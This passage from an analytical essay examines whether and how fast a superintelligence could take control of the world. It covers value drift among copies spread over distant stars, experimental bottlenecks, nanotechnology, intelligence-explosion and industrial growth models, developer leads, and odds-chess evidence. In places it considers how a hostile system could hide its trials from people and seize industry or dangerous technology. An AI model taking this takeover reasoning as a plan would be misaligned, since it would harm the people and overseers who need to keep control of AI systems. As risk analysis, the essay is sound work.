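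An agent could avoid the problem if its goal referred only to its own inputs, such as a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, because designers care about the outside world and the agent might manipulate the signal instead. But a superintelligence with such a goal would only have to protect the signal to succeed.

### Command across light-years

On Earth, a ruler could consult all its copies within a fraction of a second. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light-years away, so getting an answer from a copy there would take over eight years. A copy at that distance would have to deal with surprises and design successors on its own.

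Sending out the copies may be easier than keeping their values the same. MacAskill estimates that the Sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way at close to the speed of light. Each could carry an AI system and machines to build an industrial base, including radio telescopes to receive further instructions. MacAskill also suggests that star systems might be much easier to defend than to attack, so whoever first held one could keep it indefinitely. That would help a ruler's values survive as long as every settlement shared them, but it would also protect a settlement whose values had drifted, because the ruler could not force it to return to the original ones.

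### Easy and demanding values

These difficulties matter much more for some values than others. MacAskill and finm (2025), in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, compare reaching a nearly ideal future to sailing to an island, which is easier if the island is large and visible. The same applies to a superintelligence's goals. If it only wants to keep one machine running, many possible futures would satisfy it, and it can easily check whether the machine is running. Its copies are unlikely to disagree about the result, and none of them needs to be light-years away.

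Some outcomes maintain themselves. A system whose goal was human extinction would have nothing more to do once humans were gone. A system whose goal was to rid the Earth of all civilisations would have to keep watching for new ones. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build one if most other mammals survived.

A system whose goal was to make as many paperclips as possible could easily count them, but it would have to spread across many star systems, where it could not correct copies of itself that stopped pursuing this goal. It could still tolerate some losses, because the paperclips made elsewhere would serve its goal.

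The most demanding values require continuing fine control of a complex world. A system that wanted a society to flourish in a particular way would have to keep deciding what flourishing meant as people and technology changed, and make sure that its successors would judge this the same way. It could make the task much easier by redesigning people to want what it wanted for them, but not if it also valued their freedom to choose for themselves.

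## How much can be discovered without experiments

A superintelligence might need technology that nobody has invented yet, to gain control of the world or to get what it wants afterwards. People invent things by alternating between thinking and experimenting. A superintelligence would be far better at thinking, so how quickly it could invent something depends largely on how much experimenting it could skip.

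### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky wrote the short story *That Alien Message* (2008) to argue that a superintelligence could skip a great deal of experimentation. In the story, the average IQ on Earth is 140, and the stars begin to flicker in a code, one bit per second. The flickering stops after about a month and a half and 4,194,304 bits, which form a single picture of another universe. The next picture arrives ten years later. By then people suspect that the first one shows objects in five-dimensional space, and from the next few pictures they infer how those objects move.

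Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He suggests that a superintelligence watching a falling apple on a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, although it would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis".

The computational physicist titotal replied in 2023 that the frames would show an apple speeding up as it falls, but not that masses attract each other, which is the central idea of Newton's theory. Two apples dropped side by side appear to fall in parallel. By Newton's law, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds, with nothing else acting on them, each would move about a billionth of a metre. (titotal's figure for this movement is about ten times too small, which doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes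 on an apple billions of times harder. To measure the attraction between two objects in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kg, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

Many other theories fit the same frames. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or objects might simply speed up unless something stops them. Even if masses do attract, the frames can't show how the force changes with distance. Over a one-metre fall near the Earth's surface, the pull grows by about three parts in ten million if it follows Newton's inverse-square law, and by about five if it follows an inverse-cube law. The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton was just as hard to get, and included a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century.

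Einstein built general relativity partly on the fact that a person in a closed cabin can't distinguish gravity from acceleration. A clever reasoner might therefore arrive at the theory from the spaceship example, and Yudkowsky claimed no more than that. titotal argues against the stronger claim that the superintelligence would think Newton's theory probable. titotal's reason is that what matters is whether the superintelligence could use the knowledge to achieve anything. This seems the right test for whether it could control the world, since nobody can build much on one untested theory among thousands.

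The story itself shows why new data matter. After most of the world's best minds had studied the first picture for ten years, two theories of it remained. The first 128 bits of the second picture, about two minutes of flickering, were enough to reject one.

### When the data fit several theories

The general rule comes from probability theory. For two theories A and B,

odds of A against B after the data = odds before × (probability of the data if A is true ÷ probability if B is true)

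If both theories predict the data equally well, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same, however intelligent the reasoner is. A superintelligence would think of more theories, work out their consequences more accurately and choose better starting odds, perhaps by giving more weight to simpler theories. But the simplest theory that fits three frames may be that things fall at a steadily increasing speed, with no mention of masses. titotal illustrates the danger with pictures of an apple and some grass that turn out to be computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's.

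Yudkowsky accepts that one bit of data can't, on average, eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. Choosing between a million equally likely theories therefore takes at least 20 bits. A comment on the blog Overcoming Bias compares two reasoners who each receive one bit a day. One eliminates half of the remaining theories each day, and the other eliminates a quarter. With a million theories, the first finishes in 20 days and the second in 49. (The comment gives these figures for a billion theories, but a billion would take 30 and 73 days.) Even the first reasoner couldn't finish sooner without getting data faster.

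Video provides new information more slowly than its millions of bits per frame suggest, because most of those bits repeat what earlier frames have already shown. titotal asks what the 21st frame of a falling apple adds to the first 20, and compares collecting more of the same data to using a better camera in a dark room with the lens cap on.

In practice, a superintelligence would start with far more than three frames. It could read nearly everything people have published, including the results of Cavendish's experiment. It may be able to make some discoveries just by connecting results already in those records. titotal expects that an AI system with the same experimental results people had would work out physical laws much faster than they did, but doesn't expect it to do so without those results.

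### What limits the returns to intelligence

Economists ask how much output an extra worker or machine would add. An air force with too few planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes asking the same question about intelligence. He imagines millions of copies of an AI system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He argues that five things would limit what those copies could achieve.

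| Limit | Example | Possible way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Replace some animal experiments with laboratory tests on cells |
| Missing data | Physicists have many theories about particles but too little data to choose between them | Build a bigger particle accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Chaotic systems are unpredictable, and it is hard to isolate one part of human metabolism | For metabolism, invent better measuring tools; for chaos, very little |
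| Human constraints | Laws, habits and governments slow down change | Improve the system of clinical trials |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

Amodei expects these limits to hold intelligence back severely at first, but he expects it to find ways around many of them over time. A limit on what a superintelligence could do this month may therefore be weak evidence of what it could do in twenty years.

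For biology, Amodei predicts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10, mainly because a few discoveries, mostly new tools and techniques, drive much of the field. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Some discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. This evidence is only suggestive, because successful scientists also tend to have better laboratories, and people still had to test CRISPR in living cells. Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, because too many experiments would have to work the first time.

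Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) replies that human imperfections, institutions and laws will slow progress more than Amodei thinks. Neither side offers a measurement. Amodei also assumes an AI system that respects the law and avoids harming people, so the disagreement applies differently to a system trying to take control. A hostile system could ignore the rules on clinical trials, but it would still need people to supply materials, run equipment or ignore what it was doing until it had machines to replace them.

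### The experimental bottleneck

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, turns the first of Amodei's limits into a model. An agent has a list of ideas and tests them one at a time. Intelligence, written β, is the probability that it picks the best idea on the list. Otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction *r* of the ideas are productive, then

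chance that a test is productive = β + (1 − β) × *r*

Suppose that one idea in ten is productive. An agent with β = 0.9 picks a productive idea 91% of the time, and one with β = 0.1 does so 19% of the time, so the first makes progress about 4.8 times as fast. If productive ideas are extremely rare, the advantage approaches 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or nine times. Luuk treats this ratio as a ceiling on what greater intelligence can add, but it follows from how the model scores intelligence. If people scored 0.001 instead of 0.1, the ceiling would be 900 times, and nobody knows which score is right.

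Another of Luuk's results depends less on that choice. In computer simulations, an agent that always chose perfectly needed 9.4 units of time when each test took one unit, and 902 when each test took 100. In both cases it wasted no tests, but it still had to do about nine, one after another, and perfect judgement couldn't make them faster.

A large advantage over people also doesn't guarantee fast progress. When Luuk added many useless ideas to an easy problem, the superintelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one rose from 1.8 times to 7.5 times. This was because the ordinary agent wasted far more time, while the superintelligent agent's time rose only from 12 steps to 13.

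Luuk also writes that reasoning about ideas with no connection to existing theories, concepts or measurements has "near-zero expected value". This is plausible, since there are endless such ideas and no way to tell which ones to pursue. But the claim doesn't cover all reasoning without new evidence. A superintelligence would reason from what people already know, and would have little reason to spend time on unconnected ideas.

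Such reasoning can be very valuable. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it only in 2012, and Luuk says that the prediction became knowledge only then. But the prediction had already given physicists something to look for, which helped to justify building the machine that found it. An agent also doesn't need certainty before it acts. In 1945 the United States used one of its two atomic bomb designs without a full test, because physicists were confident that it would work. They did test the other, more complicated design before it was used. Their confidence in the untested design was based on years of measurements, so theory replaced only the final experiment.

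Luuk's historical argument mixes two kinds of missing knowledge. Luuk points out that Archimedes, though brilliant, could not have discovered relativity, because he lacked algebraic notation, calculus, records of the planets and later experiments on light. A faster mind could have worked out the algebra and calculus by itself, but not the results of the experiments. Luuk acknowledges that the model leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone, which is the kind that AI systems produced most impressively in 2026.

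### Where a computer can run the test

Mathematics needs no laboratory, and AI systems produced many new mathematical results in 2026. Genewein and colleagues mention a single batch of hundreds of manuscripts, many written so that a computer can check every step. They also list a machine-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much quantum computers can speed up certain calculations. A computer can represent the objects studied in such work exactly, so an AI system can try an idea, find the mistake and try again without waiting for something to grow or be built.

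Such results could matter outside mathematics, for example in cryptography. Much of the cryptography that protects the internet relies on certain mathematical problems being too hard to solve in practice, which nobody has proved. An AI system could look for faster ways to solve them and test its ideas entirely on a computer. Luuk argues that a theorem gives nobody physical control until someone builds something with it. That is less reassuring for cryptography, because the methods are themselves mathematical and already in wide use. Replacing them is also slow. In 2016, the US standards agency NIST asked for new methods that could resist quantum computers, and it published the first finished standards in 2024.

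A proof about a physical theory can't show how well the theory describes the world. Genewein and colleagues also mention an AI-constructed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that, with a suitable outside force, a solution can break down in finite time. But real water consists of molecules, and only measurements can show where the equations stop describing it.

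Recorded data can replace some trials in other fields. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala points out that chess players spend more time studying old games than playing. They guess a master's next move, then look it up, which gives them feedback without an opponent. An AI system could test its predictions about people against the many conversations recorded online. Sotala thinks it could master mathematics and software security with little outside interaction, though it would probably need new experiments in physics. The fields that require few experiments might be enough to give it the power to steer the world.

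However, records only show what people did in situations that have already occurred. They include no example of how a government responds to a serious conflict with a superintelligence.

### The dispute over molecular nanotechnology

In many takeover stories, the decisive invention is molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things by placing individual molecules. *That Alien Message* ends with this invention. The humans in the story learn the physics of the aliens' universe, design tiny machines by simulation, and trick the aliens into making the first parts. Everything works, and the aliens never suspect anything. This takes three days for the aliens but half a billion years for the humans, who also learn a great deal from the aliens' published experiments.

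Living cells prove that some molecular machines are possible. Eric Drexler, the engineer who did most to popularise the idea, argued from the 1980s onwards that far more general ones are possible too, and supported this with detailed calculations. The chemist Richard Smalley objected in the early 2000s that the machines' "fingers" would themselves be made of atoms, making them too thick to handle single atoms and too sticky to release them. Drexler replied that his designs needed no such fingers. In *A Matter of Size* (2006), the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or accurate such systems might become, and recommended research that produced experimental demonstrations.

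A superintelligence could probably settle some of this by calculation, since scientists know the laws that govern atoms very well. But the computation needed for an exact answer grows exponentially with the number of particles, so designers have to use approximations. An approximation that is excellent for familiar molecules can be wrong for new ones, and it may take an experiment to find out whether it is.

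AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is the best evidence that AI can replace such experiments. Its predictions are more accurate than those from decades of physical modelling. But it learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had already measured, and nobody has comparable data on working nanomachines.

A design that has to work the first time needs very accurate predictions, because small risks add up. A design that depends on 50 independent predictions, each 95% likely to be right, has only about an 8% chance of working. That chance rises to about 95% if each prediction is 99.9% likely to be right. A superintelligence might reach that accuracy, but it would have trouble knowing that it had without testing some of its predictions. For this reason, Genewein and colleagues include reshaping matter with nanobots among the things a superintelligence may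 not be able to do.

### Shortening the wait

Experiments could take less time than they do now. Suppose one of 64 samples is contaminated and each test takes a week. Testing them one at a time takes about 32 weeks on average. With 64 sets of equipment, a laboratory could test them all in one week. A cleverer method needs only six tests. The laboratory numbers the samples from 0 to 63 in binary, which takes six digits. For each digit, it mixes together some of every sample that has a 1 in that place. It then tests the six mixtures at the same time, and each result gives one digit of the contaminated sample's number. This method needs six sets of equipment instead of 64, but it still takes a week.

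Parallel trials help much less when each experiment depends on the last. If a project needs ten experiments that each take a month, and each result determines the next experiment, the project will take at least ten months even with a thousand laboratories. Better theory or testing every likely second step before the first result arrives could reduce the number of rounds, but the second method soon requires too many experiments. If each experiment has three possible results, preparing for every outcome would mean nearly 20,000 experiments in the tenth round alone.

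If a share *s* of a project's time is waiting that nothing can shorten, the greatest possible speed-up is 1 ÷ *s*. A project that spends a tenth of its time on such waiting can go at most ten times faster. As thinking gets faster, waiting takes up a larger share of the total time, and some scientists who use AI already report growing backlogs of untested ideas. New equipment can help only after people have built it, and how quickly they can build it depends on factories and energy supplies.

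Simulation can eliminate some rounds of experiment, as when engineers test a new wing on a computer before building it. It works well where earlier experiments have confirmed the rules in the program, but it can't reveal a rule that nobody put in. Studying titotal's computer-generated apple, for example, would never reveal that real masses attract.

In medicine, the length of a delay can depend heavily on what is being tested. Amodei argues that many clinical trials are slow because the drugs barely work. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many patients, so a drug with a dramatic effect needs a much smaller trial. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in about nine months. But a treatment meant to double the human lifespan would be much harder to check. Amodei concedes that researchers might develop one within ten years and not yet know that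 it works. A reliable early sign of ageing would shorten the wait, but researchers would first have to show that it predicts how long people live.

Each physical trial also risks exposing a superintelligence that is hiding from people, because a trial needs a laboratory, materials and usually someone's help, and a failed one may attract attention. Luuk's argument doesn't rule out two quicker routes that require no new physical invention. The system could work entirely through computers or gain access to dangerous technology that people have already built and tested.

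## Models of how fast a lead could become physical power

Even a superintelligence that needed no new inventions would need machines, energy and materials to hold out against armed states. Growth models estimate how quickly it could get them. Some describe how fast AI could improve, which determines how far a leader could pull ahead. Others describe how fast an industry run by machines could grow.

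### Growth that feeds on itself

Most models of AI improving AI start from one equation:

rate of improvement = k × Aʳ

A is the AI system's capability, k sets the overall speed, and r measures how strongly greater capability speeds up further progress. The table shows what happens if A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year.

| r | Rate of improvement when capability doubles | Capability after six months | Capability after ten years |
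|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stays the same | 1.5 | 11 |
| ½ | Rises 1.4-fold | 1.56 | 36 |
| 1 | Doubles | 1.65 | About 22,000 |
| 2 | Quadruples | 2 | Infinite after one year |

If r is below 1, capability keeps rising but its percentage growth slows. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, capability reaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Hardly anyone expects that to happen literally. The equation must stop describing the real process before then.

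Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how economists' models of research give a value for r. More AI researchers speed up progress, but doubling their number less than doubles it, because they duplicate some of each other's work. Each discovery also tends to make the next one harder. If λ is the strength of the first effect and β the strength of the second, and AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, then

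r = 1 + λ − β

With λ = 0.7, growth runs away if β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) but not if β = 0.9 (r = 0.8). The outcome therefore depends on small differences in two quantities that are very hard to measure. In this version, A is the efficiency of the AI systems, so the model describes growth in the number of AI workers but not in their intelligence.

### Each round takes time

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but an AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and shows that if it has a minimum, capability can't become infinite by any date, however large r is. For example, if every round takes at least a week, there are at most 52 rounds in a year, and each adds a finite amount.

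A singularity is possible only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Ord uses a 1985 example from Ray Solomonoff, who imagined AIs taking over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit within four years. If the rounds instead took 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their total would grow without limit and there would be no singularity, even if each round brought a vast improvement.

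Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but training a better model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making process could take decades. The faster kinds of improvement affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so they would probably soon run out.

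Growth can still be fast under this correction, although it can't become infinite. If Solomonoff's doublings could never take less than a week, speed would eventually double 52 times a year, which is an increase of more than four million billion times. Growth can also keep accelerating without a singularity. If capability rose by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, it would be about 310 times higher after a year.

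*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar limit by another method. It divides the extra research productivity that an improvement brings by the rate at which research gets harder. If this ratio is above 1, improvements amplify with each development cycle, but by no more than the ratio itself. With a ratio of 2 and a six-month cycle, an initial gain can at most double every six months. Extra staff and computing power can't raise that maximum unless they also shorten the cycle or strengthen the feedback.

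Burtsev's simulations also show how much such models depend on their inputs. When the strength of the feedback rises from 0.5 to 15 and everything else stays the same, the time from human-level AI to superintelligence falls from about 53 years to less than six months. Burtsev chose these values for illustration, and no direct measurements exist to narrow them down.

### Where the growth would stop

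Ord sketches a plausible course for an intelligence explosion. Capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI systems take over more of the work, the time between generations falls and growth accelerates. Once that time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling. This assumes that each generation multiplies capability by the same factor. If each generation only added a fixed amount, growth in the fast phase would be linear.

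Ord lists six possible ceilings:

- The limits of intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner needs experiments and can lose an unbalanced game.
- The resources available, since the solar system has only one star.
- The type of hardware, since the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The type of algorithm, since the same may be true of the best possible neural network.
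- Training data, which contain little about skills that people can't easily put into words.
- Flaws in the system that starts the process, which could halt it before any of the other limits.

An explosion that ended at one of the lower ceilings might produce a system well short of the superintelligence in the takeover arguments. A ceiling would also help rivals catch up. Once the leader stopped improving, a developer six months behind could reach the same level six months later, so the leader would have to turn its lead into a more lasting advantage before then.

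### What a head start is worth

If two developers follow the same exponential path and one is ahead,

lead in strength = 2^(lead in time ÷ doubling time)

| Speed of growth | Three-month lead | Six-month lead | Two-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every month | 8 times | 64 times | About 17 million times |
| Tenfold a year | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 100 times |
| Doubling every year | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 4 times |

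The middle row is close to Genewein and colleagues' estimate of recent growth in computing power, spending and algorithms combined. If productivity doubled monthly, the 10,000-fold productivity advantage that Grace's reading group discussed would require a lead of about 13 months. If it doubled yearly, the lead would have to be about 13 years.

The meaning of these multiples depends on how capability is measured. Ord points out that chess strength can be defined so that the ratio between two players' strengths is the odds of one beating the other. On that scale, a player 64 times as strong wins 64 games for every one it loses. The same gap is about 720 points on the usual Elo scale. If capability means the number of copies a developer can run, 64 times as much means 64 times the workforce. None of these figures can be converted directly into a degree of control over the world.

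Current leads are short. Epoch AI, a research group, found that since January 2026 the best models anyone can download have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. The gap may be larger than public tests suggest. An earlier comparison on 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones, which developers can't prepare for as easily. These comparisons also leave out any stronger models that companies haven't released.

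At tenfold growth a year, a four-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of about two, which is far too little to dominate anyone. With monthly doubling, the same lead would be a factor of 16. A lead of today's length therefore becomes dangerous only if growth speeds up enormously and the followers don't close the gap first.

Copying would help rivals close a software lead. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) notes that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on training techniques from American companies. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance rose with computation, was enough to make similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also train on the outputs of any model they can buy access to. Anyone who stole the model file would gain the whole software lead at once, but would still need the chips to run the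 model.

Copying may be harder late in an intelligence explosion than it is now. If AI systems did nearly all the research, few people would know enough to leak it, and a highly capable system might be much better at keeping intruders out. In Burtsev's model, sharing makes it harder for one developer to get far ahead, but it also brings superintelligence sooner. Three developers who learn a lot from one another get from human-level AI to superintelligence in about 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for three secretive ones.

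All these figures describe leads between developers. An AI system itself has such a lead only if it can use its developer's computers and money for its own ends.

### Factories that build factories

Software can double in weeks because copying it costs almost nothing, but steel, robots and power stations take longer. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how much longer, using US government data on what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to predict America's steel needs in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

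Binder assumes that AI can do all the work that people do, including physical work through robots, and that nobody invents anything new. The machine economy would then make everything it needs, including its own workers, and its output would double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. Today, people consume about four fifths of what they produce, and much of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building more factories would be pointless without people to staff them. Robots remove that obstacle, so an automated economy can put nearly all its output into growth.

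Some of the assumptions matter little. Binder finds that making robots and chips ten times as expensive would hardly change the result, because they are a small share of total output. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock, replacing labor that costs $30 an hour, would pay for itself in six weeks. Giving up fossil fuels would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. If people consumed half the output, the doubling time would be 20 months.

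The assumption of complete automation matters far more. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because people freed from the other tasks could do the remaining ones. That works only if they can learn those tasks and are willing to do them. Workers who refused to help a hostile system could stall a far larger share of the economy than the share of tasks they do.

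Growth would also start out slower than the headline figure, because today's economy has few autonomous robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, then two more to double again. If the automated sector began at 1% of the size of the existing economy and doubled every year, it would need almost seven years to match that size. Binder calculates that a two-year head start means four times the production, but in the early years the leader would still be producing very little.

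Other growth models give far lower figures. RAND, an American research organisation, simulated the years 2025 to 2045 and found that AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to annual economic growth. If growth would otherwise be 2% a year, output would double in about 12 years. Binder considers standard growth models unsuitable for an economy in which machines build the workers, because these models treat labour and capital as two broad totals. Which approach one chooses depends mostly on whether one expects AI to replace physical labour entirely.

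### Outgrowing everyone else

Forethought asks whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through growth alone. Under ordinary exponential growth, a country with 60% of world output keeps that share. If more output pays for more machine workers and research, so that larger economies grow faster, the leader's share rises.

Suppose one bloc starts with 60 units of output and everyone else has 40. Each bloc's growth rate is proportional to its own output, and the leader begins at 10% a year. Under the equation Forethought uses, the leader has 67% of world output after five years and 86% after nine. Its share reaches nearly 100% just before the ten-year mark, when its output becomes infinite in the model.

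Ord's minimum generation time suggests that both blocs would reach a maximum growth rate instead of a singularity. The leader's final share of output would still depend heavily on that rate. In this example, the leader reaches it five years before the others. If output can double at most once a year, the leader's output settles at 32 times the others', a 97% share. If it can double at most once every five years, the leader's output settles at only twice the others', a 67% share.

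Outgrowing the rest of the world also depends on keeping the leader's economy separate from everyone else's. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the other countries traded with one another, their bloc would be three times as large and would outgrow the United States. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc needs to start with more than half of world output. It considers this plausible for the leader in AI, because Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. Cutting off trade would still be costly, since no country makes every machine and material needed for advanced chips.

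Forethought finds the spread of technology the hardest objection to answer. AI systems built in the United States might tell workers in Germany how to make better robots in German factories, because that is where the workers and factories are. Much of the new industry would then be outside the leading country, and rivals could take apart any robot they bought. Forethought thinks the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop this spread, which a democracy with competing companies might not make.

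A single AI system might be far better at coordination, but it would start with much less. In Forethought's example of one company outgrowing the world, the company acquires $1 trillion of factories and machines and has nine months before rivals catch up in AI. To exceed the rest of the world's $400 trillion, it would have to double its capital every month. Forethought estimates about one doubling a year soon after human-level AI, and at that rate it would take nearly nine years. Forethought later judged the company's success more plausible, because rapid software progress might come first and lead to much faster physical growth.

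A larger economy brings military power only indirectly. Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* includes the claim that having twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. Economies have recently taken about 30 years to double. But the claim holds only if the extra output comes from better technology. The United States produces about eight times as much as Britain, which is three doublings, but its technology isn't 90 years ahead.

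Forethought deliberately leaves out military intervention. This is a serious omission if a superintelligence is seeking control, because years of visible industrial growth would give armed opponents time to attack before it could defend itself. However, opponents might not dare to attack if it controlled one of the strongest states.

If the leader got far ahead, it could make its position permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever collected the rest would have far more energy than all its rivals combined. A country that only had better technology would lose its advantage once others copied it.

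### Chips, grids and power stations

Well before then, a growing AI system would need chips and electricity on Earth. To model this, Burtsev assumes that superintelligence takes 100 times as much computing power as human-level AI, and that the available supply grows by about 28% a year. In the scenario used for this test, the software alone would take about 12 years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence.

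If eight times the necessary computing power already exists when human-level AI arrives, the supply stays ahead of what the software needs. If only twice as much exists, the supply has to grow 50-fold, which takes about 16 years and delays superintelligence. If only three quarters of what is needed exists, even human-level AI arrives a little over a year late.

These delays depend mostly on the assumed growth rate. By Genewein and colleagues' figures, better hardware and higher spending have recently combined for nearly fourfold growth a year. At that rate, a 50-fold increase would take about three years. That would no longer delay a 12-year transition, but it would make up most of one that the software could otherwise complete in six months. But spending can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year for long, and with better hardware alone, the increase would take almost ten years.

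Electricity could be one limit on how fast a lead becomes physical power. The International Energy Agency has projected that data centres will roughly double their electricity use by 2030, and connecting large new users to the grid often takes years. A superintelligence could design more efficient software or build power stations next to its data centres, but the stations would take time to build, and people would notice them.

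### Who has to adopt the technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think the whole process would be much slower, because a technology changes the world only when people use it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they separate four stages: developers improve a model, companies turn it into products, users learn to work with them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model mainly speeds up the first. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the cost of not replacing it is enormous.

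Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay gives evidence that the delay can last decades. They examined about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Organisations had good reason for caution. One tool for detecting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

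The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users set the pace, and that courts and hospitals are among the most cautious. AI companies, for example, need no one else's approval to use their own systems for research. It admits that industry has more barriers, especially where companies would have to build robots and refit factories, but expects AI systems to help overcome them. Binder adds that AI workers would spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or railways, because employers could simply give them tasks.

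A system that directed its own robots would not have to wait for people to change their habits. This is a good answer to the argument that customers and office routines change slowly, but it assumes that the robots exist. Until the system had enough robots to mine, build and repair without human help, it would depend on people for land, permits, parts and electricity. Most of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would apply during those first years, when the system would also be easiest to stop.

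A government that wanted the new industry could shorten that period considerably. In wartime, states have converted car factories to make aircraft within a year or two by overriding the usual rules and guaranteeing payment. Binder expects competition to push governments to support the new industry, because a country that refused the robots would fall behind one that allowed them. In that case, people would build much of the industrial base, and the AI system would only need to gain control of it later.

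Because of such outside limits, Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI systems improving one another would lead to superintelligence. They concede that their view is more likely to be wrong if AI systems achieve such self-improvement. The existence of a superintelligence would be strong evidence that AI research had overcome the obstacles to building one, but it wouldn't show how long the remaining obstacles in factories, grids and governments would take to overcome.

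## Experiments with games that start unequal

A superintelligence would probably begin with far fewer resources than the people resisting it. Games can directly test how large a material disadvantage superior skill can overcome. The best evidence comes from odds chess, in which the stronger side starts without one or more of its pieces. People have had little chance against the best chess engines in even games for about twenty years, but odds can make the games competitive again.

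Most of the recent matches involve Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source engine based on the ideas behind Google DeepMind's AlphaZero. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela's odds versions had played over a million games on the website Lichess by December 2025. Many of the results come from the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs these versions on home computers and tunes their settings. Kaufman isn't a neutral observer, but the games are public, so anyone can check the scores.

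Chess ratings make such results comparable. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%, counting a draw as half a win. On the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, a typical International Master is rated about 2400, a grandmaster 2500 or more, and the world's best players over 2700.

### Results at knight, rook and queen odds

At knight odds, Leela beats even the best players by wide margins at blitz, in which each side has only a few minutes for the whole game. In January 2025 Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, lost 8.5–0.5 at three minutes plus two seconds per move, as Kaufman reported in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, who was ranked second by May, lost 14–2.

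More thinking time helps people, though they may need a lot of it. Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman had 15 minutes plus ten seconds per move and still lost 14 of 18 games to Leela, winning two. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin had an hour plus 30 seconds per move and beat Leela with two wins, one loss and five draws. Leela spent only a second or two on each move. Kaufman suggested in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that ten minutes plus five seconds per move would make knight odds about even for Nakamura.

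Nakamura then tried rook odds at blitz, expecting the extra material to make more of a difference, and lost 9.5–4.5 (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). In November 2025, 17 players in Jerusalem played Leela at rook odds with 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. Leela won 18 games, drew eight and lost five. The players' average rating was 2166, so Leela without a rook performed like a player rated about 2320 with a full set of pieces. Many of the players were young and probably stronger than their ratings.

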